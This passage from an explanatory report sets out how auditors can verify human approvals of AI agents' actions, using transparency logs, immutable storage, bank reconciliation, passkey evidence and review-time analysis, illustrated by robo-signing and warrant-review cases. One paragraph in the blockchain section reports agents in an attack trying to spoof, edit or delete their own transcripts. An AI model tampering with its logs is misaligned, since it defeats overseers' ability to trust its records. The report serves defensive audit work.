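A company could also pay another organisation to keep the log. In June 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force published a proposed standard for such services, RFC 9943, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026). It generalises Certificate Transparency to signed statements of any kind. Its examples are all about software, but they include release approvals, and nothing in the format prevents its use for wire transfers. Figuera found no draft from the responsible working group that applies it to agents' actions.

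For Chen's wire, the company would submit the signed approval, or only its hash if the details are sensitive. The transparency service would verify the signature against its list of trusted keys and apply its registration policy, which might require the approval to name a policy version. It would add the approval to its log and only then return a receipt containing an inclusion proof signed by the service. An auditor can check this receipt offline. It is separate from the authorization receipt in Schrock's draft, which covers the approval itself. *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts*, a companion standard by Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, defines the format of the service's receipt.

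The service must also put its registration policy and its list of trusted keys in the log, so an auditor can take an approval from March, look up the policy in force that day and repeat the service's checks. The standard requires the log to be append-only and to show everyone the same sequence, but it lets the service choose how to ensure this. The service may use trusted hardware, agreement among several computers, or cryptographic evidence. An auditor therefore has to ask which one a service uses, and whether the operator owns it.

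Log entries may not appear in the order they were signed, so an auditor could wrongly assume that an approval listed before a refusal came first. If a service's signing key leaks, the service may roll its log back to a point before the leak. This would also remove genuine approvals made after that point, and an auditor could conclude they were never given, so the company should keep its own copies and register them again.

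### Storage that nobody can overwrite

Before these tools were common, some regulators required special storage to prevent records from being altered. Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) applies to broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. According to the SEC, the rule used to require them to keep electronic records exclusively in a format that nobody can rewrite or erase, known as WORM ("write once, read many"). The SEC amended the rule in a Federal Register release (2022), which kept WORM as an option and added an alternative.

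A firm that chooses the alternative may use ordinary storage with a complete, time-stamped audit trail. eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers* requires the trail to include every change and deletion, when it happened, and, where applicable, who made it, and to allow the firm to re-create the original. If someone at a brokerage changed an account number in an approval, an examiner should be able to see both numbers and the name of the person who changed it.

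The rule covers some approvals of agents' work. It requires firms to keep copies of the business communications they send, "and any approvals thereof", for at least three years, the first two in an easily accessible place. If a brokerage's AI agent drafts an email to a client and a supervisor approves it, the firm must keep the approval for at least those three years, which is six times the EU AI Act's minimum for logs.

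Neither write-once, read-many (WORM) storage nor an audit trail requires cryptography. WORM storage prevents edits after a record arrives, but the firm still decides what to write to it, and an outsider can't tell from a copy of a file whether it came from that storage. An audit trail is only as reliable as the controls on the people who administer it. The SEC can rely on both more than a private auditor could, because its staff can demand records immediately and the firm faces penalties for falsifying them. A brokerage that sent its Merkle roots to a witness would also give its customers' auditors something to check the records against.

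The system must also automatically verify the "completeness and accuracy of the processes for storing and retaining records". This check can detect a record lost between the approval software and the archive, but not a payment that never reached the approval software.

### Matching approvals to wires

The methods above protect false entries as well as true ones. If Chen's assistant approved the wire with Chen's password, they will preserve the words "approved by J. Chen". Birkholz and colleagues write that registering a statement proves only who issued it, and they warn that issuers can choose which statements to register. An approval that nobody recorded leaves no gap in the chain, because no entry ever existed. Numbering the entries doesn't reveal the omission, because software that bypasses the log doesn't assign the approval a number.

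The recipient of a statement can guard against its omission from the log by requiring a receipt proving it was registered. If the payment system rejects any approval without a receipt, the company can't use an approval while keeping it out of the log. This doesn't catch payments that bypass the payment system. To find those, the auditor has to start from a list of payments that the approval software didn't produce.

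The auditor should get the list of wires directly from the bank, for all of the company's accounts, including any that the agent isn't supposed to use. The auditor then picks out the wires that needed approval, without relying on the agent's labels. Chen's policy covers first payments of more than $100,000, so the auditor checks whether the company had ever paid the receiving account before, and adds up payments made to the same new account within a few days. For each of these wires, the auditor then looks for a receipt with the same account, amount, currency and payment reference.

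Suppose the bank's list for one quarter contains 41 wires that needed approval, and the company has 41 receipts for approvals it used. The totals agree, but the details don't:

| Finding | Wires | Receipts | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything matches and the approval came first | 36 | 36 | The gate worked as intended |
| Wire with no receipt | 1 | 0 | Someone went round the gate; the system lost the receipt |
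| Receipt shows a different account | 1 | 1 | Someone changed the account after approval; staff corrected a typing error without asking again |
| Wire left before the approval | 1 | 1 | Someone approved it afterwards to tidy the file; one clock was wrong |
| Two identical wires, one receipt | 2 | 1 | Two payment systems accepted the same approval; the bank processed one order twice |
| Receipt with no wire | 0 | 2 | The bank connection failed; the wire went out the following quarter |
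| Total | 41 | 41 | |

Unless the company can explain them, four of the wires lack a valid, timely approval: the one with no receipt, the one to a different account, the one sent before its approval and one of the duplicates. An auditor who compared only the totals would have missed all four. The bank's list also shows three $80,000 wires to one new account in a single week. None needed approval by itself, so they aren't among the 41, but together they look like one $240,000 payment that somebody split.

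Some mismatches arise because a bank converts the currency or deducts a fee, so the auditor should compare the receipt with the amount the company instructed the bank to send. Two lists in different time zones can also put the same wire on different days. It is worth resolving these mismatches first because the auditor also draws a sample from the reconciled list for closer examination.

Matching the records against the bank's list can't reveal missing refusals, because the bank never hears of a wire that Chen refused. The attempt numbers in Schrock's draft could help if the system that issues them keeps its own list. Each number should then end in an approval, a refusal or an expiry, and a number with no outcome needs explaining. This list is weaker evidence than the bank's when the company also runs the system that issues the numbers.

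If an agent deletes files from a cloud service, the provider's activity log can take the place of the bank's list. Other actions, such as changing a row in the company's own database, may have no outside list because nobody outside the company sees them.

### Receipts signed by the receiving service

Figuera proposes a design, called Sello, that would make the outside list a standard part of every agent's work. The service that receives an agent's request signs a record of what it was asked to do and what it did, encrypts the record so that only the agent's owner can read it, then publishes it to a public log with witnesses. If the bank took part, it would sign a receipt for the $240,000 wire with a key that the accounting agent and its operator don't have, so neither could forge the receipt or change it later.

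Such a receipt shows that the agent sent the wire, but not that Chen approved it. In an audit of approvals, receipts would replace the bank's list in the matching exercise and make the exercise possible for services that don't currently provide a list.

Figuera tested the speed of the cryptography on a laptop. Creating a receipt took a median of about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took about 0.28, and an owner could check 100,000 receipts in around 32 seconds. The test used a simulated log on the same machine. It didn't measure delays on a real network, and it didn't include an attack on the system or a trial with a working service. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero and sees no reason yet for services to take part, although a legal duty or a link to payment could give them one.

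Figuera compares Sello with seven other systems and marks all seven as lacking signatures by the receiving service. But in the same paper, Figuera describes one of them, Signet, as having a receiving server that holds a key and signs its responses. Signing by the receiver therefore isn't unique to Sello, though Sello may still be the only one of the eight designs with all the features Figuera wants.

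The design also allows omissions. An agent that acts without calling a participating service produces no receipt, and a service that colludes with the operator can sign a false one. The log could also return only ten of twenty matching receipts, and those ten would still pass every check. To address this, Figuera suggests having the log sign a statement that its answer is complete, having the owner download the entire log, or having services publish to several logs. Valsorda described a similar limit in the keyserver and expected a tool for provably complete searches to be ready before the end of 2026.

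When a company runs its own agent, it is the owner and holds the only key that can decrypt the receipts, so it can refuse to open unfavorable ones. It can't hide that they exist, because a reference to the agent's credentials stays readable in the log, and an auditor who knows that reference can count the entries. Figuera suggests also letting services encrypt each receipt to a regulator's key, but hasn't built this.

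### Blockchains and simpler witnesses

*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) suggests hashing selected events, such as approval requests, decisions and the details of the action that ran, and putting the hashes on a blockchain, where the operator can't alter them. The records themselves stay in the company's storage, and services don't have to sign anything. Routine events can share one Merkle root, while important approvals get their own entry immediately.

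Brömme is responding to the July attack on Hugging Face. Investigators from the AI evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research reported about 700 participating agents and documented attempts to spoof, edit or delete transcripts. An agent that can reach its own logs may alter them without help from a dishonest employee. A hash stored elsewhere would expose a later edit but, as Brömme acknowledges, not a false record that the agent substituted before the hashing.

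The paper presents an architecture and one hypothetical incident, but no experiments on speed, cost or security. Its claims about integrity rely on well-understood cryptography, but it does not show whether a company would capture the right events in practice.

A public blockchain is a ledger copied across many computers, with new entries added only at the end. *Merkle-Tree-Based Verifiable Public Data Auditing for Cloud Object Storage Using Smart Contracts* describes it as practically immutable unless an attacker controls a large share of the network's resources. The paper also notes that storing 32 bytes is among the most expensive operations on Ethereum, one of the largest public blockchains. Companies would therefore store only a root covering thousands of approvals on the blockchain and keep the rest elsewhere, as they would with a witness.

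The blockchain's main advantage is that the auditor doesn't have to trust a few named witnesses or worry that they will shut down. But an ordinary blockchain entry doesn't show that a new root is consistent with the last one, so a company could record roots for two different logs and point each regulator to whichever one suits the company. A program on the blockchain that accepts the company's roots in a single public sequence would prevent this, though the auditor would still need a consistency proof for each step, which a witness requires before signing.

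Blockchains and witnesses also differ in timing. A blockchain anchor shows that a hash existed when the network confirmed it, and Brömme warns that the order of entries may reflect fees and delays more than the order of events. Valsorda's witnesses answered within a second. For one company's approvals, two independent witnesses and an auditor who keeps the roots would do most of what a blockchain does, for less money. Brömme accepts that timestamping services and transparency logs can fill the same role. A blockchain makes more sense when the parties can't agree on any witnesses, for example when companies in several countries don't trust each other's regulators.

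### Permanent logs and the duty to delete

Approval records contain personal data because they name the approver, and they may also name a job applicant or a patient. The agent's free-text explanation could contain almost anything. The GDPR requires firms to delete personal data they no longer need and gives people a right to erasure in some circumstances, but removing an entry from a hash chain or a Merkle tree breaks it.

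Companies usually keep the record in ordinary storage and put only its hash in the log, so they can delete the record when the retention period ends and the remaining proofs still work. Birkholz and colleagues also allow transparency services to keep only hashes, to protect confidentiality.

A plain hash may not be enough to hide personal data. Valsorda decided against plain hashes of email addresses for the keyserver because outsiders could guess the addresses, as they could account numbers. The keyserver instead uses a function that only its operator can compute but whose output anyone can check. If a user asks for deletion, the operator stops computing it for that address. An approval log can use the salted hashes described earlier. If the company deletes the random data together with the record, nobody can test guesses against the remaining hash unless the auditor still has a copy of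 the random data. In that case, the hash may still count as personal data.

Encrypting records on a public log is a less reliable way to allow deletion than publishing salted hashes, which leave nothing to decrypt. Destroying the key makes a record unreadable, but in Sello one key decrypts all of an owner's receipts, so the owner can't erase one person's data without making every receipt unreadable. The encrypted text also stays public, and a large quantum computer could break the type of key exchange Sello uses.

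Deletion also removes evidence. An auditor who finds a hash without its record cannot tell whether the company deleted an approval on schedule or is hiding a false one. Valsorda faced the same problem with the keyserver, where losing a key would look like hiding a malicious one. The company can reduce suspicion by logging each deletion as a separate entry, with the date, the retention rule and the name of whoever authorised it. An auditor can then check whether the company deleted the record on schedule or too early.

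Retention duties can conflict with the GDPR's right to erasure. That right doesn't apply to data that EU or member state law requires a firm to keep, but this exemption doesn't cover retention required by Rule 17a-4, which is US law. A US broker-dealer might have to keep a supervisor's approval for three years under Rule 17a-4 while a European client demands its deletion under the GDPR. The firm would need another ground for refusing, such as defending legal claims, and should choose one before it starts writing to a log it can't edit.

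## Whether the named person gave the approval

A complete and unaltered log can still name the wrong person. At least four events could have produced the line "approved by J. Chen, 17:24", and only one of them would comply with company policy.

| What happened at 17:24 | Evidence that points to it |
|---|---|
| Chen decided | A signature from a device enrolled to Chen, with user verification; records of Chen opening the invoice; Chen's own account of the decision |
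| A colleague used Chen's account | A sign-in from the colleague's computer; Chen on leave or in a meeting elsewhere; no signature from Chen's device |
| A script or standing rule approved | A program's credential instead of a personal sign-in; a rule number; the same short delay after every request |
| Another AI model approved | A call to the model just before the approval; a stored verdict; a setting that names a model as reviewer |

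The line looks the same in each case because it names only an account. A script that uses Chen's access token (a long password issued to programs) acts under Chen's name. An auditor should therefore ask for the event data behind the line, which usually includes the credential type, session and device.

It is often impossible to tell afterwards who used a shared account. If three people in the finance team know the password for "treasury-approver", that account's log won't show which of them approved a wire transfer. The auditor should list the approver as unknown unless another source, such as the sign-in record of the computer used, identifies the person. The same applies to a personal account if other people in the office know its password.

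### What a passkey signature establishes

A signature from Chen's phone rules out most of the alternatives if the phone verified its user. WebAuthn responses contain one flag for presence, which a touch can set, and a separate flag for user verification. Websites can make verification optional, so using passkeys isn't enough to show an auditor that the named person gave the approval. Schrock tells verifiers to check the verification flag in every signature made with the recommended class of key.

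The phone compares the fingerprint with those stored on it and reports only that the check succeeded. If Chen has also registered a spouse's fingerprint, the spouse can produce the same flag, and so can anyone who knows the PIN. The signature therefore shows that an enrolled key signed this wire after somebody unlocked it locally, but not who unlocked it or whether they were paying attention. Proving that the identifier "jchen-controller" belongs to a person called Jordan Chen is outside the scope of Schrock's draft.

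Phone makers and password managers also copy many passkeys between a user's devices, and some let users share them with other people. Newer versions of WebAuthn include a flag showing whether a key can be copied. A company that says its approvers' keys never leave their devices should be able to show the auditor that flag for each key.

### Enrolling approvers and removing them

Everything the signature proves about Chen depends on enrolment, the step at which the company registers a public key as Chen's. If the company emailed Chen a link and accepted whichever device opened it, the key is evidence only that its holder could read Chen's email that day. The key is much better evidence that its holder is Chen if someone in human resources checked Chen's passport against the employment file and watched Chen register the phone. An auditor should ask for the enrolment record of each approver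 in the sample, including who checked the approver's identity, against what, and when.

Replacement keys deserve the same scrutiny as first ones. If someone loses a phone and the help desk replaces the key after one phone call, it has lowered the standard of identity checking for that approver, however careful the original enrolment was. A replacement shortly before an unusually large approval is worth investigating separately.

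The company keeps the keys in a directory. In Schrock's design, each entry contains the approver's identifier, public key, key class, roles, and the key's validity period. Replacing a key adds a new entry and ends the old entry's validity period, so an auditor can still check an old signature against the key that was valid at the time.

Schrock wants the organisation to sign the directory with its own key, to keep the firm that runs the approval service from registering false keys. If the organisation delegates signing to the service, an administrator or several existing approvers must countersign every new entry. Verifiers should treat a directory that only the service has signed as only the service's claim, even if the approvers' keys are well protected. Schrock acknowledges that the reference software doesn't yet apply this rule.

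These rules protect the company from its software supplier, but they help a regulator much less if the company is under suspicion. Chen's employer signs the directory and may run the approval service too. An outsider would want an independent link between key and person, such as a certificate from a provider that checked Chen's identity itself. A cheaper option is for the outside auditor to keep dated copies of the directory's root hash, which at least shows that nobody added a key later and backdated it.

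When Chen enrols a security key, the device can supply a hardware attestation, which is a statement of its make and model signed with a key that the manufacturer installed. The company can then confirm that the private key is in hardware designed to prevent copying. The attestation usually identifies a model, not a particular unit, and contains nothing about the owner. Many consumer passkeys don't supply one. To connect the device with Chen, the auditor still needs the enrolment record and perhaps the company's list of issued equipment.

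An organization also has to end or restrict a person's key when they leave or change jobs. Suppose payroll shows that Chen left on 30 September, but the directory ended the key on 14 October. A signature dated 7 October would pass the offline check because the directory still listed the key as valid. The auditor should compare the leaving dates in payroll with the dates the directory ended each key, and examine every approval signed in between. Internal moves are easier to miss. If Chen transfers to marketing, the key may rightly stay valid for approving advertising invoices while Chen's authority over wires ends, so the directory has to record the change of role.

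A deputy's authority needs its own record. Under Schrock's rules, a deputy can approve only what both the grant and the principal's authority allow. If Chen may approve up to $500,000 and authorises a deputy for wires up to $150,000, the deputy can't approve the $240,000 wire. If Chen loses the authority to approve wires, the deputy loses it too. The draft recommends at most two links in such a chain, each signed separately. The reference software doesn't check these records yet either, so an auditor may have to check them by hand.

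### Separation of duties and two-person approval

Separation of duties means that whoever proposes an action can't also approve it. If Chen told the accounting agent to pay this supplier and then approved the wire, one person controlled both steps. Software that compares the initiator's and approver's identifiers will find no conflict, because the agent and Chen have different ones. An auditor should find out who instructed the agent and count that person as the initiator.

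The draft has an optional field that refers to the agent's outside identity and the delegation it was acting under. Schrock warns verifiers not to treat the field as proof of either, but an auditor can use it to determine which delegation record to look for. That record should name the person behind the agent.

Under a two-person rule in Schrock's format, each approver signs a separate statement about the same wire transfer, and one signature alone gives no authority. If the agent supplied an explanation, it must be identical in both statements. A difference doesn't invalidate either signature, so the auditor has to compare the explanations as well as check the keys.

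Schrock's company used a mathematical model to prove that its checker doesn't let one person or one key fill two approval slots. The proof assumes that the directory is correct. Someone enrolled under two names would count as two approvers, and Schrock says preventing this is up to the enrolment process. Staff lists help because two approvers with the same employee number, phone or salary account are probably one person.

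Collusion is possible under either rule. Two people who agree to steal $240,000 produce the same signatures as two people who agree that the supplier is owed it. One may also have signed under pressure from the other. Schrock accepts all this and argues only that named, signed approvals make insider fraud harder. The two-person rule is still worth having, since a thief must find an accomplice, whose signature is also recorded. It works better if the approvers report to different managers and neither can decide the other's pay or promotion.

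### Checking the approval against other records

Companies have many records, made for other purposes, that can confirm or contradict the approval log. These records are most useful when a different department or an outside firm keeps them.

Suppose the session record places the 17:24 approval on a desktop computer in the finance office. The leave calendar shows Chen on holiday that week, and the building's entry system has no record of Chen's badge. The assistant's badge opened the door at 8:55. Chen might still have connected to the desktop remotely, but the remote-access log should then contain a connection. If it doesn't, the auditor has good reason to think somebody else approved the wire.

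Chen's holiday is much weaker evidence that Chen didn't give the approval if it came from Chen's own phone with user verification, because people do approve payments while on holiday. Building records are weak evidence about approvals that can be given from home. Network addresses are also only a rough guide to location, because a company's private network can make every employee appear to be at head office.

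Overlapping events can be stronger evidence. If Chen's account approved one wire from a phone in Chicago at 17:24:10 and another from a desktop in Dallas at 17:24:30, Chen can't have been physically at both devices. A rota can reveal a similar conflict over a longer period, for example when a night-shift supervisor's account approves requests at noon for a month. The auditor should first convert every record to the same time zone, since a one-hour error can create a false conflict or hide a real one.

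Interviews fill gaps in the records and can reveal that a control doesn't work. Asking Chen "Did you approve this?" invites a yes, so an auditor will probably learn more by asking how payments get approved when Chen is away, and by separately asking the assistant and the help desk the same question. The auditor can also ask Chen to reopen the request and explain why the account number looked right, though an honest approver may not remember one wire out of hundreds.

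### The robo-signing scandal

The largest known failure of this kind involved paper documents. In 2009 and 2010, lawyers for American homeowners took sworn testimony from people who had signed foreclosure documents. The Congressional Research Service's *“Robo-Signing” and Other Alleged Documentation Problems in Judicial and Nonjudicial Foreclosure Processes* describes robo-signing as having a few people sign large numbers of legal papers, including affidavits, which are written statements the signer swears are true. Courts relied on affidavits to decide many foreclosures without hearing a witness, so if the signer hadn't checked the facts, the judge had little other evidence.

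Jeffrey Stephan led a document team at GMAC Mortgage, a servicer that collected loan payments and handled foreclosures for the loans' owners. On 7 June 2010, a lawyer for Nicole Bradbury, a homeowner in a Maine case, questioned him about an affidavit he had signed the previous August. *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010) records that he signed 6,000 to 8,000 documents a month and did not remember this one. About 400 requests arrived each day. He had received three days of training for the job, with no written materials.

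Stephan testified that he compared the borrower's name and the main figures with GMAC's computer system. He didn't read every paragraph, and he didn't check whether the exhibits were attached. Apart from the amounts and the due date, he agreed that he didn't know whether the affidavits he signed were true. His staff then took them to a notary, an official who certifies signatures and oaths. Stephan never appeared before the notary himself. He estimated five to ten minutes for each affidavit, but at even five minutes, 400 documents would take more than 33 hours a day. (Some of the 400 were simpler papers.)

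Other signers gave similar accounts. In ProPublica's *Read the Depositions That Sparked the Foreclosure Scandal*, a OneWest Bank employee said she spent no more than 30 seconds on each document. Beth Ann Cottrell of Chase said she had no personal knowledge of what she signed, but had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge". An approver who relies on a colleague's unrecorded check also has little or no personal knowledge of what they approve.

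These people had at least signed their own names, whereas people at DocX, a company that prepared mortgage documents for servicers, signed other people's. Almost 1,300 documents with the signature of one DocX employee, Linda Green, reached the deeds office of Essex County, Massachusetts. According to the Associated Press' *Mortgage industry document 'robo-signing' continues*, the signatures were in 22 handwriting styles, and Green had many different job titles.

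Signing in someone else's name was company policy at DocX. A Justice Department statement of facts, which accompanied a settlement with DocX's parent company, describes managers directing authorised signers to let others sign in their names without the clients' knowledge. DocX hired temporary workers as signers because they cost less, and some could sign thousands of documents a day. Notaries then certified the documents as genuine. The Justice Department's *Former Executive at Florida-Based Lender Processing Services Inc. Sentenced to Five Years* puts the total at more than a million documents over six years. Lorraine Brown, who ran DocX, was sentenced to five years in prison.

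County officials could tell from the handwriting that several people had been signing Linda Green's name. In a typed log, the name would have looked the same all 1,300 times. Electronic approvals have no handwriting, and the nearest substitute is device and session data, so companies have good reason to keep that data as long as they keep the approvals.

### What investigators found and regulators required

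The *Interagency Review of Foreclosure Policies and Practices* (Federal Reserve, OCC and OTS, 2011) covered 14 mortgage servicers that together handled more than two-thirds of the market. It found that signers often hadn't personally checked what they swore to. Examiners reviewed about 2,800 loan files, but they based this finding mainly on interviews with staff and the servicers' own assessments. The files alone would have given a milder impression, because the borrowers in them were seriously behind on their payments, the servicers generally had the documents they needed to foreclose, and errors in the amounts owed were typically under $500. An auditor who only recalculated the figures could have concluded that the signers were doing their job.

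The regulators also criticised missing audit trails. Servicers often couldn't show how the figures in an affidavit matched their internal records at the time of signing. American Banker's *Government Reports Detail Pressure on Foreclosure Workers* reported that the inspector general of the US housing department reviewed 36 foreclosures at JPMorgan Chase and found documentation of the amount owed in only four, with the wrong amount in three of those. The same inspector general used a shipping log to work out how many documents one Bank of America manager had signed. The log was kept to track parcels, so nobody had a reason to understate the number. Mortgage News Daily's *OIG Audit* gives the total as 67,908 in two years, or 93 a day including weekends.

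In April 2011 the regulators took enforcement action against all 14 servicers and two of their suppliers. The servicers had to hire independent firms to review foreclosures from 2009 and 2010, as OCC's *Correcting Foreclosure Practices* (2012) explains. In 2012 a $25 billion settlement required the five largest servicers to keep records of every foreclosure notarisation by their employees or contractors, according to the National Notary Association's *Record of notarizations mandated by National Mortgage Settlement* (2012). New York separately banned "surrogate signing" by DocX and its parent company and required them to state each signer's authority accurately, as National Mortgage Professional's *Robo-Signing Practices Net $1.9 Million for NY State in Settlement* reported.

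The *Settlement Term Sheet* (2014), a later agreement with another servicer, Ocwen, required signers to review the evidence themselves, sign and date by hand, and give their true name, employer and title. It banned signature stamps, except where courts allowed electronic filing. Ocwen had to give staff reasonable time, keep proof of their training, and avoid paying them by volume in ways that encouraged haste.

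The signature rules would have stopped DocX but not Stephan, who signed his own documents under his own title. The rules on personal review, time and pay addressed his case. Secure keys for approvers serve the same purpose as the signature rules, so a company that buys them still needs rules on personal review, time and pay.

### Standing permissions

An agent that asks for approval at every step soon annoys its user, so developers offer standing permissions. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a user who approves a command can also tell the agent not to ask again about similar ones, and administrators can set such rules for a whole company. These permissions save reviewers from repeatedly approving the same harmless command, but each later action runs without anyone looking at it.

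A log is misleading if it labels an action "approved by J. Chen" when Chen approved only the rule that allowed it. Chen might have created the rule in March, and the agent might have applied it in September without a new human decision. The record should identify the rule, its exact scope, who created it and when, its expiry date, and each action that relied on it. An auditor can then ask whether Chen had authority to create the rule and whether the September action was within its scope.

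Signed records make it easy to test whether Chen approved this wire or gave a standing permission. If Chen approved this wire, the data Chen signed contains its hash. If the data contains the hash of a rule, or the signature is older than the request, Chen gave a standing permission. Schrock's draft separates the two: a company can use a receipt once to issue a limited permission covering several operations, but it can't present that receipt again as the approval for each one. An agent whose plan grows beyond what the approver signed needs a new approval.

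Other records of authority can look like approvals. *Authorization Evidence Chains* (Schrock, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of receipts: those showing that a person delegated authority to an agent, those showing that a policy permitted an action, and those showing that a named human approved the action. A file containing only the first two kinds, even if they are valid, does not show that a human approved the action.

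### AI models as approvers

Some products pass the decision to another AI model. In Claude Code's auto mode, for example, a separate model decides whether many actions may run without asking the user. This can catch a dangerous command that a tired person would have let through, and the model can check more actions than any human reviewer could. But it doesn't satisfy a rule that requires a person's approval.

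The record should therefore put the model in the approver field, with its version, the instructions and evidence it received, and its verdict. A separate field can name the employee who decided to use a model as reviewer. If the model refers difficult cases to a person, the record should show which ones, because only those can contain a human decision. The auditor should also check whether the reviewing model is the same as the one running the agent. Two copies of one model may misread an invoice in the same way, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that the invoice was read correctly.

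It is harder to tell when a human approver has handed the work to an AI. Chen could paste the request into a chatbot, read "looks fine" and unlock the phone. The signature would be genuine, and the approval log would contain no trace of the chatbot. Evidence from academic reviewing suggests that people do this. Pangram, a company that sells AI-detection software, estimated in November 2025 that AI had written about a fifth of the reviews submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Detection software makes mistakes, so that estimate may be wrong. It also can't show how often payment approvers do the same, because a controller whose job depends on catching fraud has different incentives from an unpaid reviewer of research papers.

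When someone approves by clicking a button, there is no text for such software to analyse. The auditor can instead compare the approval with the company's records of chatbot use and check whether the approver opened the invoice. The auditor can also ask the approver to explain a recent decision, since someone who read only the chatbot's answer will struggle with details it left out. A company that allows approvers to use AI summaries should store each summary with the approval and a record of which original documents the approver opened.

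## What review time and approval rates show about attention

On 20 October 2011, Ralph Gulko, a lawyer at the New Jersey debt-collection firm Pressler and Pressler, approved a lawsuit against Daniel Bock. Nobody disputed that Gulko had approved it himself. The dispute was over whether he had reviewed it properly, because the firm's computer records showed that he had the file open for four seconds.

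### Four seconds on a lawsuit

Midland Funding bought Bock's credit card debt of about $8,000 and hired the law firm Pressler to collect it. Bock later sued Pressler in federal court. Judge Kevin McNulty (2014), in *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler and Pressler, LLP*, described the firm's process for preparing complaints as almost entirely automated. Software and several teams of non-lawyers checked Midland's data for gaps, wrong addresses, bankruptcies and claims that were too old, then filled in a standard one-page complaint. Gulko was the only lawyer who saw it. He had the complaint on one screen and a summary of the data on another. If the two matched and nobody had flagged a problem, he typed "GD", for "good", and the system added his electronic signature and sent the complaint on for filing.

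Gulko reviewed 673 complaints that day, approving 663 and rejecting 10. Even if he worked eight hours without a break, he averaged under 43 seconds on each. On some days he reviewed as many as 1,000, which would average under 29 seconds each over the same hours. These averages are useful because they don't depend on Bock's file being typical. If every review had taken four seconds, Gulko would have finished all 673 in 45 minutes. The opinion gives the review time for only one file, but an auditor with access to the same system would ask for all of them.

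US law bans debt collectors from making false or misleading representations. Courts had already held that a collection letter from a lawyer is misleading if no lawyer has meaningfully reviewed the case, and McNulty applied the same rule to lawsuits. A lawyer who signs a complaint implies that they drafted or carefully reviewed it and made a reasonable inquiry into whether the facts and the law support it. The judge held that "a four-second scan" was not enough review, though he accepted that people could disagree about how much is enough.

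The evidence also showed that nobody at the firm had looked at the credit card agreement or the document that transferred the debt to Midland, although the complaint began by stating that Midland owned the account. Gulko's review would probably have failed the test even if he had studied his two screens for ten minutes. McNulty also considered that the four seconds might have mattered less if Gulko had learned what those documents contained in some other way. An auditor who finds a very quick approval should likewise ask what the approver already knew. If Chen had spent the morning on the phone with the new supplier, approving the $240,000 wire in 20 seconds might have been reasonable, and the phone records would show the call.

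Pressler appealed. In 2016 the appeals court set the judgment aside without deciding whether four seconds was enough. It asked McNulty to decide first whether Bock had suffered a concrete enough harm to sue in federal court, a requirement the Supreme Court had just addressed in another case. McNulty (2017), in *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler & Pressler, LLP*, found that Bock had and restored the judgment, with damages of $1,000.

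### Three minutes on a search warrant

Police in the United States often need a judge's approval before they search a home or a phone. The judge reads an officer's sworn affidavit and decides whether it gives good enough grounds. In Utah, officers apply through an online system. *Unwarranted Warrants* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025), a Harvard Law Review study, analysed 33,465 of these applications, which nearly 120 judges reviewed between March 2017 and January 2020.

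The system records, to the second, when the officer submits an application, when the judge first opens it and when the judge decides. The study measured review time from the first opening to the decision. As far as the researchers know, no other state records the opening time. Without it, an application that waited two hours in a queue would appear to have been reviewed for two hours. An approval gate that logs only the request and the decision also can't distinguish waiting from review.

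The median review took about three minutes, and roughly one application in ten got a decision within 60 seconds. Judges approved over 93% of applications at the first submission and 98% eventually. The mean review time was much higher than the median, at almost 23 minutes, because a few applications stayed open for days and one for more than four months.

The median approved affidavit was 979 words long. An average adult, who reads nonfiction at about 238 words a minute, would need just over four minutes to finish it. Reading it at 650 words a minute, which is faster than most people scan a text for a particular word, would still take 90 seconds. The researchers concluded that judges had skimmed or not finished at least half of the affidavits they approved.

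Judges and lawyers who saw the early results suggested several innocent explanations for the short review times. To test these, de Figueiredo and colleagues removed the applications that might have distorted the result. The median review time for approvals, 2 minutes 50 seconds overall, barely changed.

| Suggested explanation | Test | New median for approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Drink-driving warrants are short and formulaic | Leave them out | 3:11 |
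| Judges can skip text they have just read in a similar application | Leave out near-duplicates | 2:38 |
| Judges need only glance at an application they have already sent back | Count first submissions only | 2:53 |

Another suggestion was that judges skip the standard wording and the officer's qualifications. The researchers trained a language model to pick out the factual parts, which had a median length of 465 words. An average reader could read that much in about two minutes. The typical review looks better on this measure, but many were still too short for the judge to have read even the facts.

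The study's most striking result is that longer affidavits hardly took longer to review. The correlation between length and time was 0.069, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect straight line. The researchers call this effectively zero. However, this kind of correlation is very sensitive to extreme values, and they had removed only the 17 reviews that lasted more than 60 hours. If a judge opened a short affidavit and went to bed, that review stayed in the data. The study's own medians for different types of crime suggest a clearer relationship:

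| Type of crime | Median length (words) | Median approval time | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle | 659 | 1:58 | 335 |
| Drugs (only 31 warrants) | 852 | 2:08 | 399 |
| Property | 1,149 | 3:22 | 341 |
| Violent | 1,190 | 3:17 | 362 |
| Other | 1,403 | 3:25 | 411 |
| Vice and morals | 1,416 | 3:49 | 371 |

The last column divides one median by the other, so it gives only a rough pace. Judges generally spent more time on the types of warrant with longer affidavits. The researchers also found a statistically significant relationship between length and review time after controlling for other factors. The judges seem to have adjusted their review time to the amount of material, but at a pace that left little time to weigh it.

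Judges also took longer to deny an application than to approve one, with medians of 6:54 and 2:50, even though a judge could in theory deny an application at the first missing element. The researchers think judges expect to approve and slow down only when something looks wrong. Typing may account for part of the gap, since a judge who denies an application has to give a reason before the clock stops.

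The researchers acknowledge several limits. Their review times are maximums, because a judge may have taken a phone call with the affidavit open. There is no agreed standard for how long a review should take. They had the text of approved applications only, because the state doesn't keep the others for long, so they couldn't check whether the denied ones were longer or more complicated. A company that wants to analyse its own reviewers should therefore keep refused requests in full. Some judges also reported that the software had ended their session in the middle of a review. The researchers found no sign that this had restarted the timer, but said their version of the data might not show it.

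The researchers don't attribute the results to poor judging. A Utah judge on warrant duty also handles arrest warrants, protective orders and bail decisions, often late at night. They also read a random sample of approved warrants. Some were unconstitutionally vague, some relied on uncorroborated evidence, and some contained important errors that the judge had missed. These examples are better evidence of poor review than any of the timings, because they show that judges approved flawed warrants.

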